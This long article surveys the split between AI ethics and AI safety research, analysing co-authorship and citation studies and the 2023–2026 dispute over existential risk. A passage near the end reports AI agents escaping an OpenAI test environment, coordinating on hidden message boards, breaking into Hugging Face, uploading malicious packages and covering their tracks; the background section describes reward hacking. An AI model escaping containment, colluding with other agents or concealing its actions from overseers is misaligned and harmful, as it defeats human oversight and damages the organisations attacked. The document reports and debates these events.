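# The divide between AI ethics and AI safety as a barrier to researchers changing fields

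## The two research communities and what switching involves

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Researchers in AI ethics study fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI, mostly in systems that companies and governments already use. Researchers in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from highly capable systems, whether someone misuses a system or people lose control of it. Many people in AI ethics have skills that safety groups look for, such as testing a system for behaviour its makers did not intend, but few appear to have moved to AI safety.

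One possible reason is hostility between the communities. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at the AI company OpenAI, said in a talk that year that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, repeats the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He calls it overly pointed, but with more truth in it than one might wish.

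### A typical question from each field

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model that predicts risk helps staff on a child maltreatment hotline decide which calls to pursue. A typical question in AI ethics is whether such a model treats different groups of families fairly. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues won a prize in 2018 for their study of the Allegheny model. Their study is an example of fairness research, which defines, measures and reduces unequal treatment by algorithms. Others in AI ethics work on privacy, deepfakes, intellectual property or the energy that AI systems consume.

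Much of this work is sociotechnical, meaning it studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The hotline staff matter as much as the model, since they can follow its score or ignore it. Researchers in the field also worry about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. If designers check risk scores against later decisions to remove children from their homes, they are testing how well the model predicts an agency's decisions, which may or may not correspond to maltreatment.

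The standard example in AI safety is a cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded when an office is free of messes. The robot could collect the reward by disabling its cameras so that it detects no mess, or by covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Designing a reward that only cleaning can earn is a problem in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

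Researchers in AI ethics also use the word "alignment", but they tend to ask whose goals the system serves. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe alignment as a problem of control for safety researchers and a problem of justice for ethics researchers. In their sketch, safety researchers often trace a failure to a wrongly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers trace it to institutions whose old inequities the system reproduces at scale.

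### Where the fields came from

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent artificial mind would need. Bostrom (2002) supplied the field's central term in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called a risk "existential" only if it was both global and terminal, meaning that it threatened human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential, but included a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, people give it a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating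 device, killing the person who asked.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, was an early source of people and money for AI safety. It also tied the field to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is the first priority.

These writers also considered fairness. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) open *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with a hypothetical bank whose mortgage algorithm rejects Black applicants even though the bank has hidden race from it. A test with ten equally qualified applicants reveals the pattern. They suggest that if the algorithm were transparent enough, an auditor might find that it relies on addresses in poor areas. They then turn to machines with general intelligence, and they use "AI ethics" as the name for the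 whole discipline, including its work on general intelligence.

The 2016 paper on concrete problems brought safety into ordinary machine learning. Earlier discussion had mostly been hypothetical and speculative, as Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote when Google published it. Amodei and colleagues narrowed the subject to accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and sorted accidents by what went wrong:

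- The designer wrote down the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (negative side effects), or it games its reward as described above (reward hacking).
- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot should throw out stray candy wrappers and keep stray phones, and nobody can answer a question about every object (scalable oversight).
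- The objective is right and the learning goes wrong. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or it applies habits from an office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

None of this requires a superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They strongly supported work on fairness, privacy, security, economics and policy, but left it out because they considered accidents a different class of problem. The agenda that made safety respectable in machine learning therefore treated fairness as a related but separate field.

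Some friction over priorities existed well before the 2023 open letters on AI risk. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer. She said researchers kept getting up to insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues. This is one observer's impression, and it comes from an organisation with a stake in the debate.

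Fairness research had meanwhile grown through workshops, and the main one had run for over four years by early 2018. Its organisers then started a full conference, now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which was called FAT* until just after the 2020 meeting. For the first meeting, at New York University's law school in February 2018, ACM FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 attendees from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. The MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and several technology companies funded it.

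The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) took place in New Orleans the same month. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute among the sponsors, and the opening panel was about superhuman intelligence. At 11:15 the next morning, a session on bias and fairness immediately followed one on value alignment, in the same room and with the same chair. *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective, reports that over 300 people registered and the event sold out. The two communities therefore had a common venue, and whatever later kept researchers apart was not the lack of one. The extent of their separation can be measured, usually by homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group.

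### What counts as AI safety

People disagree about what "AI safety" covers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses the term narrowly to mean long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, a system with competence as broad as a human's. Häggström likewise characterises the field by its focus on existential risk, but he rejects calling ethics "near-term" and safety "long-term". He thought "long-term" was confusing because many experts expected the critical systems within the decade, whereas earlier forecasts had put them decades away.

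By contrast, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. A hiring system that wrongly screens out women is unsafe by this definition. The 2016 accident framework can be extended just as easily. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches each of three problems from that framework to a real system in use.

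Two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), make the fullest argument for defining AI safety broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they propose that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but argue that in practice those researchers often speak and act as though the field covered only catastrophes from future systems. They support this with definitions and mission statements that they selected and did not count, so their evidence shows that the narrow usage is common among prominent people but gives little indication of how common it is among the field's other researchers.

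Proponents of a broader definition of AI safety point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Interpretability (the study of how a model computes its outputs), resistance to adversarial inputs and training on human preferences all apply to everyday harms as much as to catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training text. A definition limited to catastrophic risk would cover only part of this work.

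Under a narrow definition of AI safety, if two teams ran nearly the same experiment, only the team that connected its result to future catastrophe would count as doing safety. The people willing to make that connection in a paper are the ones who already share that concern, so in practice the definition keeps others out of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while they resist regulation. They also reject restricting the field to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical and governance research.

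Their definition of safety research covers much fairness research but not all of AI ethics. It excludes work on who may legitimately hold power over others, and work on explanations that people deserve whether or not an explanation prevents harm. It also mostly excludes work on accountability as justice for those already harmed. Even fairness research is a borderline case when scholars dispute that anyone can measure fairness, because the definition assumes that one can recognise the harm in question.

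One defence of the narrow definition is that a broad field would give catastrophic risks less priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would keep whatever priority it earned by reducing harm, though they suspect it would not earn more than other work. A better defence draws on the older texts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the engineer of a toaster or a reactor can foresee the relevant events and design for them, while the builder of a general system cannot list the situations it will be used in and therefore needs different methods. Bostrom adds that people learned to manage ordinary dangers by trial and error, which does not work when the first error is fatal. If both arguments are right, this is a distinct problem that needs its own specialists, and it is reasonable for them to want a name for it.

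The practical argument for a broad field also looks weaker than it first appears. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a narrow field with a broad one that ranks every project purely by expected harm reduction. The broad field does better because they have stipulated that it ranks projects correctly, but real funders and reviewers would not always do so. By their own account, work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, so a broad field might well drift towards it for that reason alone. This objection doesn't affect the explanatory argument. The two fields do share methods and causes, and Häggström too describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis, with the overlap most obvious in research on large language models.

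If AI safety is defined broadly, a fairness researcher who reduces harm already works in it and has no field to switch to. The question of why researchers stay in AI ethics therefore makes sense only under the narrower definition given at the start of this section, in which AI safety concerns severe harm from capable systems, including misuse and loss of control.

### Five things a researcher may change

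Switching means changing one's main research problem from one in AI ethics to one in AI safety. The researcher's method, employer or funder, venue and label may or may not change too. Suppose a computer scientist audits hiring algorithms by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores.

| What she changes | Before | After | Has she switched? |
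|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Does the hiring system score equal applicants unequally? | Does an AI agent behave differently when nothing suggests that anyone is monitoring it? | Yes |
| Method | Comparing outputs for paired applications | Tracing how the model represents gender internally | No |
| Employer or funder | A university, with a foundation grant | An AI company's safety team, which wants its hiring product audited | No |
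| Venue | FAccT | A general machine learning conference | No |
| Label | Fairness researcher | AI safety researcher, in the broad sense | No |

She could change the problem and keep nearly everything else. The study of the agent uses her old technique of changing only one feature of the input and comparing the outputs. Her university would keep paying her, AIES might publish the result, and she could still call herself a fairness researcher. Or she could join the company, take the safety title, learn interpretability and publish somewhere new, while still studying whether hiring systems discriminate. A count of switchers based on job titles would include her only in the second case. This matters for the evidence because employers, venues and titles are public, but a person's main problem often is not.

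The five changes also invite different objections. She might accept the distraction argument, which claims that focusing on existential risk draws attention, money or talent away from present harms, and so refuse to work on the problem but freely use the methods. She might find the problem interesting but refuse the funder. Or she might object to neither, but not want to lose reviewers who understand her work or colleagues who would think less of her under a new name. These cases look the same from outside because she stays where she is in each. Which of these changes did researchers resist, and why?

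## How separate the two communities are

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly write papers with others in their own field, and few of their papers discuss the other field. The evidence comes mainly from two statistical studies of publications. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined whether papers from one field engage with the other. The gap is real in both datasets, but smaller than the headline figures suggest. Neither study shows how many researchers switched fields or why the others stayed.

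### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller first released their study in December 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and the other three were FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and kept papers that matched at least one keyword and that a language model then judged to be mainly about one of the two fields. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

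Roytburg and Miller used the language model to select papers for the study and keywords to classify them. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list (2,874 papers) and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list (2,959). The remaining 609 papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then scored each author in the same way, by combining the scores of all that author's papers.

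Keywords alone are an unreliable way to classify these papers. When Roytburg and Miller tested them on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why they added the language model. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency". A fairness audit that mentions testing could therefore be classified as mixed, even though AI safety researchers would not consider it part of their field.

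Roytburg and Miller built a network that linked two authors if they had written a paper together. Of the links they counted, 83.1% joined authors from the same field, a measure called homophily. They left out everyone with only one paper in the set, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. That removed 78% of the authors and left 4,564. In a second network, which linked papers that shared an author, homophily was lower, at 71.2%. They attribute the lower figure to a small number of authors who write with both sides.

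Another measure of separation is the number of co-authorship steps between two researchers. A co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. A randomly chosen safety researcher and a randomly chosen ethics researcher have a 16.9% chance of being connected by five steps or fewer. If the field labels were assigned at random, the chance would be 21.5%.

### What the 83% counts

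Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) were mixed. The meaning of the 83.1% figure therefore depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller treated these authors' links, and they do not say.

Suppose a network has ten links. Five join two people in the same field, one joins a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and four involve a mixed author. Homophily is 5/6, or 83%, if the four mixed links are excluded, and 5/10, or 50%, if they are kept in the total. Only the first figure suggests that the two groups hardly work together.

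The other published figures help narrow down which rule Roytburg and Miller used. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of links go to others in their field, compared with 68.2% among ethics researchers. If every link either stays within a field or crosses between the two, then for each crossing link there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. That makes about 4.92 links within a field for every link across, so 4.92/5.92 = 83.1% of all links stay within a field, exactly the reported figure. If the totals had included links to a separate group of mixed authors, the three percentages could agree only if there were almost no such links. That is hardly possible if half the authors are mixed, as they are under the 5/10 rule, so that rule can be excluded.

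But the 5/6 rule fails too. A pure author has no papers with the other field's keywords. Each of these 6,442 papers has at least one safety or ethics keyword and counts towards the score of every co-author, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written any of them together. Dropping mixed authors would therefore leave no links between the two groups, and homophily would be 100%.

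The most likely explanation is that Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the field that author leaned towards, and then counted every link. In the toy example, if three of the four mixed links fell within a field and one fell across, homophily would be 8/10. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but someone could check it against their released code. If it is correct, the 83.1% means that people who lean towards one field mostly write with people who lean the same way. Roytburg and Miller describe it more strongly, as the share of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which can't be right when half the authors are mixed.

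The author figure is also partly circular, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. Two people who wrote both of their papers together have identical scores, so they always count as belonging to the same field. This would produce some homophily even if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among the authors, and the real network was far more divided than the shuffled ones. However, shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and their papers, so the test doesn't correct for the circularity.

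The 71.2% for papers is probably the better number to quote. It avoids the circularity, because each paper's label comes from its text and its links come from its authors, and fewer than one paper in ten is mixed. Chance would give about 50%, since the two fields have almost the same number of papers. The papers do divide by field, but a good deal of work on both sides is by the same people.

### The few people in the middle

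Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections. However, the table behind this claim covers authors, and shows that the 5% with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The appendix has no separate figure for papers. They make a similar slip in the caption to their first figure, which attributes the 83.1% to the network of papers.

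The more serious problem is that the figure would be close to 88.1% even without any divide. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the paths. Co-authorship works much like air travel, where most connecting routes pass through a few large airports whichever two groups of cities one compares. Even when they rewired the network, giving each author different partners but the same number of links, the top 5% carried 77.0%. The difference of 1.7 percentage points between the real and shuffled labels is statistically significant, but it is all that this test can attribute to the division between the fields.

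*What holds AI safety together?*, a post by a group of social science PhD students, describes the same pattern inside AI safety. They mapped the network of researchers behind 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that a small group with several affiliations held it together. A commenter fairly objected that 200 papers chosen from what safety researchers treat as canon is a narrow base. Still, the finding suggests that a network can depend on a few people without being divided into two hostile camps.

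Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors. Their table shows that after 200 removals, the share of paths running through the top 5% of authors had dropped by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. This contradicts their claim that connectivity between the fields fell far faster in the real network than in the randomised ones. A drop in this share also does not necessarily mean that the fields have lost contact, since the remaining paths may run through more people.

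A different result supports Roytburg and Miller's argument better. As they removed the best-connected authors, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. Well-connected people therefore account for more than their share of the contact between the fields. But reaching 90.7% required removing 400 authors, almost 9% of the network, so the contact doesn't depend on just a few people.

In the same data, 23.6% of safety pairs connect within five steps, but only 15.0% of ethics pairs do, which is lower than the 16.9% for pairs of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher. Part of the apparent distance between the fields is therefore due to ethics researchers having looser ties to everyone, including one another. Within seven steps, the share of connected pairs across the fields is only one percentage point below the average within them, and that difference is not statistically significant.

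### How much depends on the definition of safety

Roytburg and Miller use a broad definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a narrower one, limited to research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It puts robustness and explanation for ordinary systems in a separate category. A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of them the same ones that Roytburg and Miller used, and found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Under Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, the two fields were about the same size. A second language model agreed closely with the first on which papers to consider (0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only moderately on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it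 to count (0.46).

Even under this narrower definition, few safety papers were about the dangers people usually associate with the field. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, or 1.3%, on controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Both studies cover conferences, so they miss companies' self-published reports and posts on safety forums. They mostly measure the distance between AI ethics and technical research on language models. The distance from AI ethics to research on existential risk could be greater, but nobody has measured it.

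Silva and Oduro's data also suggest that the two groups seldom write together partly because they use different methods. Among safety papers, 37.6% analysed the inside of a model, compared with 2.2% of ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 10.5% of ethics papers and 1.1% of safety papers, and audits in 4.9% and 0.4%. Someone who interviews people affected by a welfare algorithm would find few safety researchers doing similar work, and would probably have few of them as co-authors even if the two groups got on well.

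Researchers in the two fields also state different aims in their abstracts. Silva and Oduro found that 77.8% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% of safety abstracts. They did not count general mentions of "harmful content" or catastrophe, which lowers the figure for safety. They also found that 37% of safety abstracts named no harm of any kind. Safety abstracts often describe what a model does, such as following a malicious instruction, without saying who would suffer from it.

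The two communities are separate even though most of their work appears at the same conferences. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of the safety papers and 65.8% of the ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language processing conferences.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Co-authorship does not reliably show whether researchers engage with each other's work, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of papers. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and found some of the safety papers through a list of 35 laboratories and other organisations. They released a first version of the study in March 2026 and a substantially revised one in October.

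They asked a language model to read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The first score, for engagement, is about how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions and priorities. A fairness paper that uses a training method from AI safety gets a 1 if it never mentions safety researchers' views. The second score, for integration, is about how far the paper brings the concerns of both fields together. Again, it isn't enough to combine a fairness measure with a robustness technique. The paper has to treat them as concerns of two fields and connect them. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four possible modes:

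| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

A paper in radical confrontation rejects the other field's framing, for example by arguing that fear of future catastrophe hides the harm existing systems have already done. A paper in compartmentalised coexistence presents the concerns of both fields side by side but doesn't address the arguments between them. A paper in critical bridging covers both fields' concerns and addresses those arguments, for example by using a safety technique to work on the question of whose values a system should follow.

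Of the papers that could be classified, 95.4% are disengaged from the other field (19 were left out because their full text was unavailable). Most papers never refer to the other field (75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers), and those that do usually refer to it only superficially.

Open hostility is very rare in these papers. The shares in the table correspond to 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. Ethics papers are over four times as likely to confront the other field, which fits the impression that ethics researchers object to safety more than the other way round. But the papers give little sign that the two communities "despise each other", as Aaronson put it. Conference papers are a poor place to look for contempt, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may have missed discussions on social media and influential safety forums.

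"Disengagement" also sounds more deliberate than it is. A paper that proposes a better measure of fairness in lending has little reason to discuss loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't give the same figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, so they don't show that 95.4% is unusual. They also exclude work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety" because they find the label's meaning unclear in practice. They call this work a natural candidate for bridging the two fields, so excluding it probably makes the fields look further apart.

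To test the language model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and a random 100 that it had called disengaged. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are respectable, but the earlier ones are a better guide to how clear the categories are, because the revised scores were not independent of the model's.

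The check on disengaged papers was also small, given that the model had placed over 3,300 papers in that mode. Even if a sample of 100 contains no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, or roughly 100 papers, while the three rare modes together contain only 163. No plausible error would overturn the conclusion that most papers ignore the other field, but the sizes of the rare modes and the comparisons between them are much less certain.

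Those rare papers give some idea of where the fields meet. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moal reasoning or with teaching systems human preferences, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness against attacks, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Papers that engaged with the other field often mentioned discrimination as a harm, but they were somewhat less likely than disengaged papers to work on measuring or reducing it. This last difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the people who usually write the bridging papers are not the technical fairness researchers whose skills safety groups want.

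The gap may be narrowing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the text of the papers year by year and found that the two sets were growing more alike, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like the typical ethics paper. They caution that researchers now use AI to help them write, which may be making all scientific prose more similar.

### No direct data on switching

None of these studies followed individual researchers over time. Roytburg and Miller came closest, because they had the names of thousands of authors and six years of papers, but they combined each person's papers into a single score. Someone who published on fairness until 2022 and on deceptive AI systems afterwards would count as mixed. So would someone who worked on both throughout, or someone who wrote only fairness papers that happened to contain the word "testing". The 51% who counted as mixed could therefore include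 many people who switched or hardly any.

Total paper counts don't show whether researchers changed fields either. Silva and Oduro found that between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 and ethics papers from 318 to 1,213. Ethics kept a steady share of all accepted conference papers, which could mean that hardly anybody left the field, or that newcomers replaced those who did. The totals also don't show how many of the new safety authors had ever worked on ethics.

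Both teams have released their datasets, so someone could sort each author's papers by date and look for a lasting change of topic. They would then need to compare how often this happens with how often the same researchers move to other fields, since most people who specialise in a subject stay in it. This method would miss people who joined a company and stopped publishing at conferences, and it would not show why researchers moved or stayed.

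Nobody in these studies asked researchers why they stayed in their field. *Studying People to Study AI*, a paper from August 2026, describes the four modes as forms of engagement among researchers, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers. A person who never mentions AI safety in print may dislike it, know nothing about it, or be considering a job in it.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disagreements lie behind the separation. One is the distraction argument, and the other is a complaint from the engineering side that recommendations in AI ethics are too vague to build into a system. They conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields share topics but seldom collaborate. Their network can't be used to test either claim, because different training, methods or buildings could explain the shortage of shared papers as well as hostility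 could. They recommend shared benchmarks and joint conference tracks, which might be worthwhile whatever the cause.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They write that private funding and differences between the communities may be the main causes of confrontation, but that they did not study either. Explaining the communities would take extensive sociological and anthropological research. Some scholars have begun that work on AI safety, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say equivalent research is largely lacking on the AI ethics community, whose members would have to decide whether to move.

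## The dispute over existential risk

Critics from AI ethics have given four main reasons for rejecting existential risk as a way of framing the dangers of AI. They say that nobody has good evidence for the extinction scenarios, while the harms of existing systems are well documented. They say that talk of dangerous machines shifts responsibility from companies to the technology, and that it repeats the companies' claims about how powerful their products are. They also argue that the focus on existential risk draws resources away from work on present harms.

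A researcher can accept any one of these objections and reject the rest. The objections come mostly from a few prominent critics, whose statements don't show how many people in AI ethics agree.

### The letters of 2023

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also asked about the automation of jobs, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

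The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Three days later, the four rejected the letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also tied the letter to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

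The Center for AI Safety followed in May with a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, and the heads of two companies building AI systems, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement named no present harm, whereas the pause letter had at least mentioned jobs.

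Within weeks the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately.

### Evidence for the scenarios

The complaint about evidence combines a factual premise with one about priorities. The factual premise is that people have documented the harms of existing systems, whereas the "powerful digital minds" in the pause letter are imaginary. The second is that effort should go where the evidence is. Mitchell put the second with some force in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

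*Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the *Nature* editorial, disputes the premise about priorities. Its title refers to the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. If one failure would do a thousand times as much damage as another, it deserves the same attention at a thousandth of the probability. Nuclear reactor operators follow this rule when they plan for meltdowns that have never happened at their plant.

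The rule is sound, but it doesn't supply evidence. Anyone can imagine a disaster big enough to deserve attention at almost any probability, so there has to be a reason to single out AI. In 2023 that reason was mostly theoretical, but by late 2026 there was more evidence for it.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and where Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, some 1,200 agents had communicated through secret message boards, where they planned the attack and tried to cover it up. METR, an evaluation group that investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had broken into four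 outside organisations, and Meta disclosed one such break-in. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. Outside researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called their actions benign.

An extinction scenario of the usual kind needs all of the following to happen:

- A system pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.
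- It gets around the measures meant to contain it.
- It works with other systems and hides what they are doing.
- People cannot stop it.
- The damage is worldwide and permanent.

The incidents are good evidence that the first three can happen, but no evidence of the last two. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and contacted the FBI, and the damage was the kind that human hackers do every week. In an earlier opinion piece in Undark, the writer saw no obvious path from current models to an AI that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it". That claim is still defensible because of the word "every", but it is much less reassuring than it was before the incidents.

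Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is a judgement about something that has never happened, and the remaining half could be far harder than the first. She also thinks that later groups of agents could hide their tracks better and that companies could cover up problems. This is more troubling for anyone who wants to wait for evidence, because a year without reported incidents would not show that the danger had passed.

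The incidents weaken the objection to AI safety as a field more than the objection to forecasts of human extinction. Safety researchers also work on severe harms that fall well short of extinction, including temporary loss of control over a system. Critics can no longer call those harms hypothetical, though they can still say that it is speculative to go from these incidents to human extinction.

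### Blaming the machine

Gebru has not conceded the point about evidence, because she interprets the incidents differently. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a September 2026 WIRED interview, in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) reposted. When a bridge falls down, she said, people ask who built it so badly, and builders need permits before they start. In her view, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were a defective product, and attention should be on the company that made them.

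She and her co-authors had made the same argument in 2023, when DAIR published their view that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". The argument is that companies choose what to build and release. If people describe the result as a mind with its own intentions, they will ask what the machine wanted instead of who was negligent, and regulators may study the machine and leave the company alone.

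Press coverage of the attack gives her some support. People at OpenAI had designed the test, chosen the models and built an environment with holes in it, yet the columnist in DT Next's *Loss of control* wrote that "no humans were involved at all". The same column quotes Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, calling the attack "GPT's first felony", a phrase that casts the software as the offender.

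Most safety advocates, however, blame the companies too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both of "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. The pause letter was addressed to laboratories. Amodei and colleagues also faulted designers, tracing accidents to poor design.

Saying that a system pursued a goal is also consistent with holding its maker liable. If a dog bites a postman, the owner can be held liable even though nobody told the dog to bite. The dog's habits still matter, because they determine what kind of fence would have prevented the bite.

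The comparison with a bridge also fails on the question that most interests safety researchers, which is whether a system behaves the same way during an inspection as it does afterwards. Bridge inspectors don't have to worry about this. The agents at OpenAI tried to cover up what they had done, so whoever inspects the next system needs methods that don't rely on it behaving the same way when watched. Gebru's argument about liability is strong, but it doesn't show that the technical problem is an ordinary one. An engineer who accepted everything she says about OpenAI's negligence would still have to solve that problem.

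The objection's claim that words like "rogue" lead people to excuse companies is plausible but unproven. An experiment could test it by showing readers two accounts of the same break-in, one with the company as the subject of the sentences and one with the agents, and asking who should pay.

### Repeating the sales pitch

Because only an extraordinarily capable system could threaten humanity, critics infer that every warning of extinction also advertises the product to investors and customers. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, Gebru said that the leaders of the AI companies were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (Democracy Now!, 2026) also reports her charge that these leaders lobby for self-regulation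 so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), another version of the interview, words this charge as "a ploy for regulatory capture".

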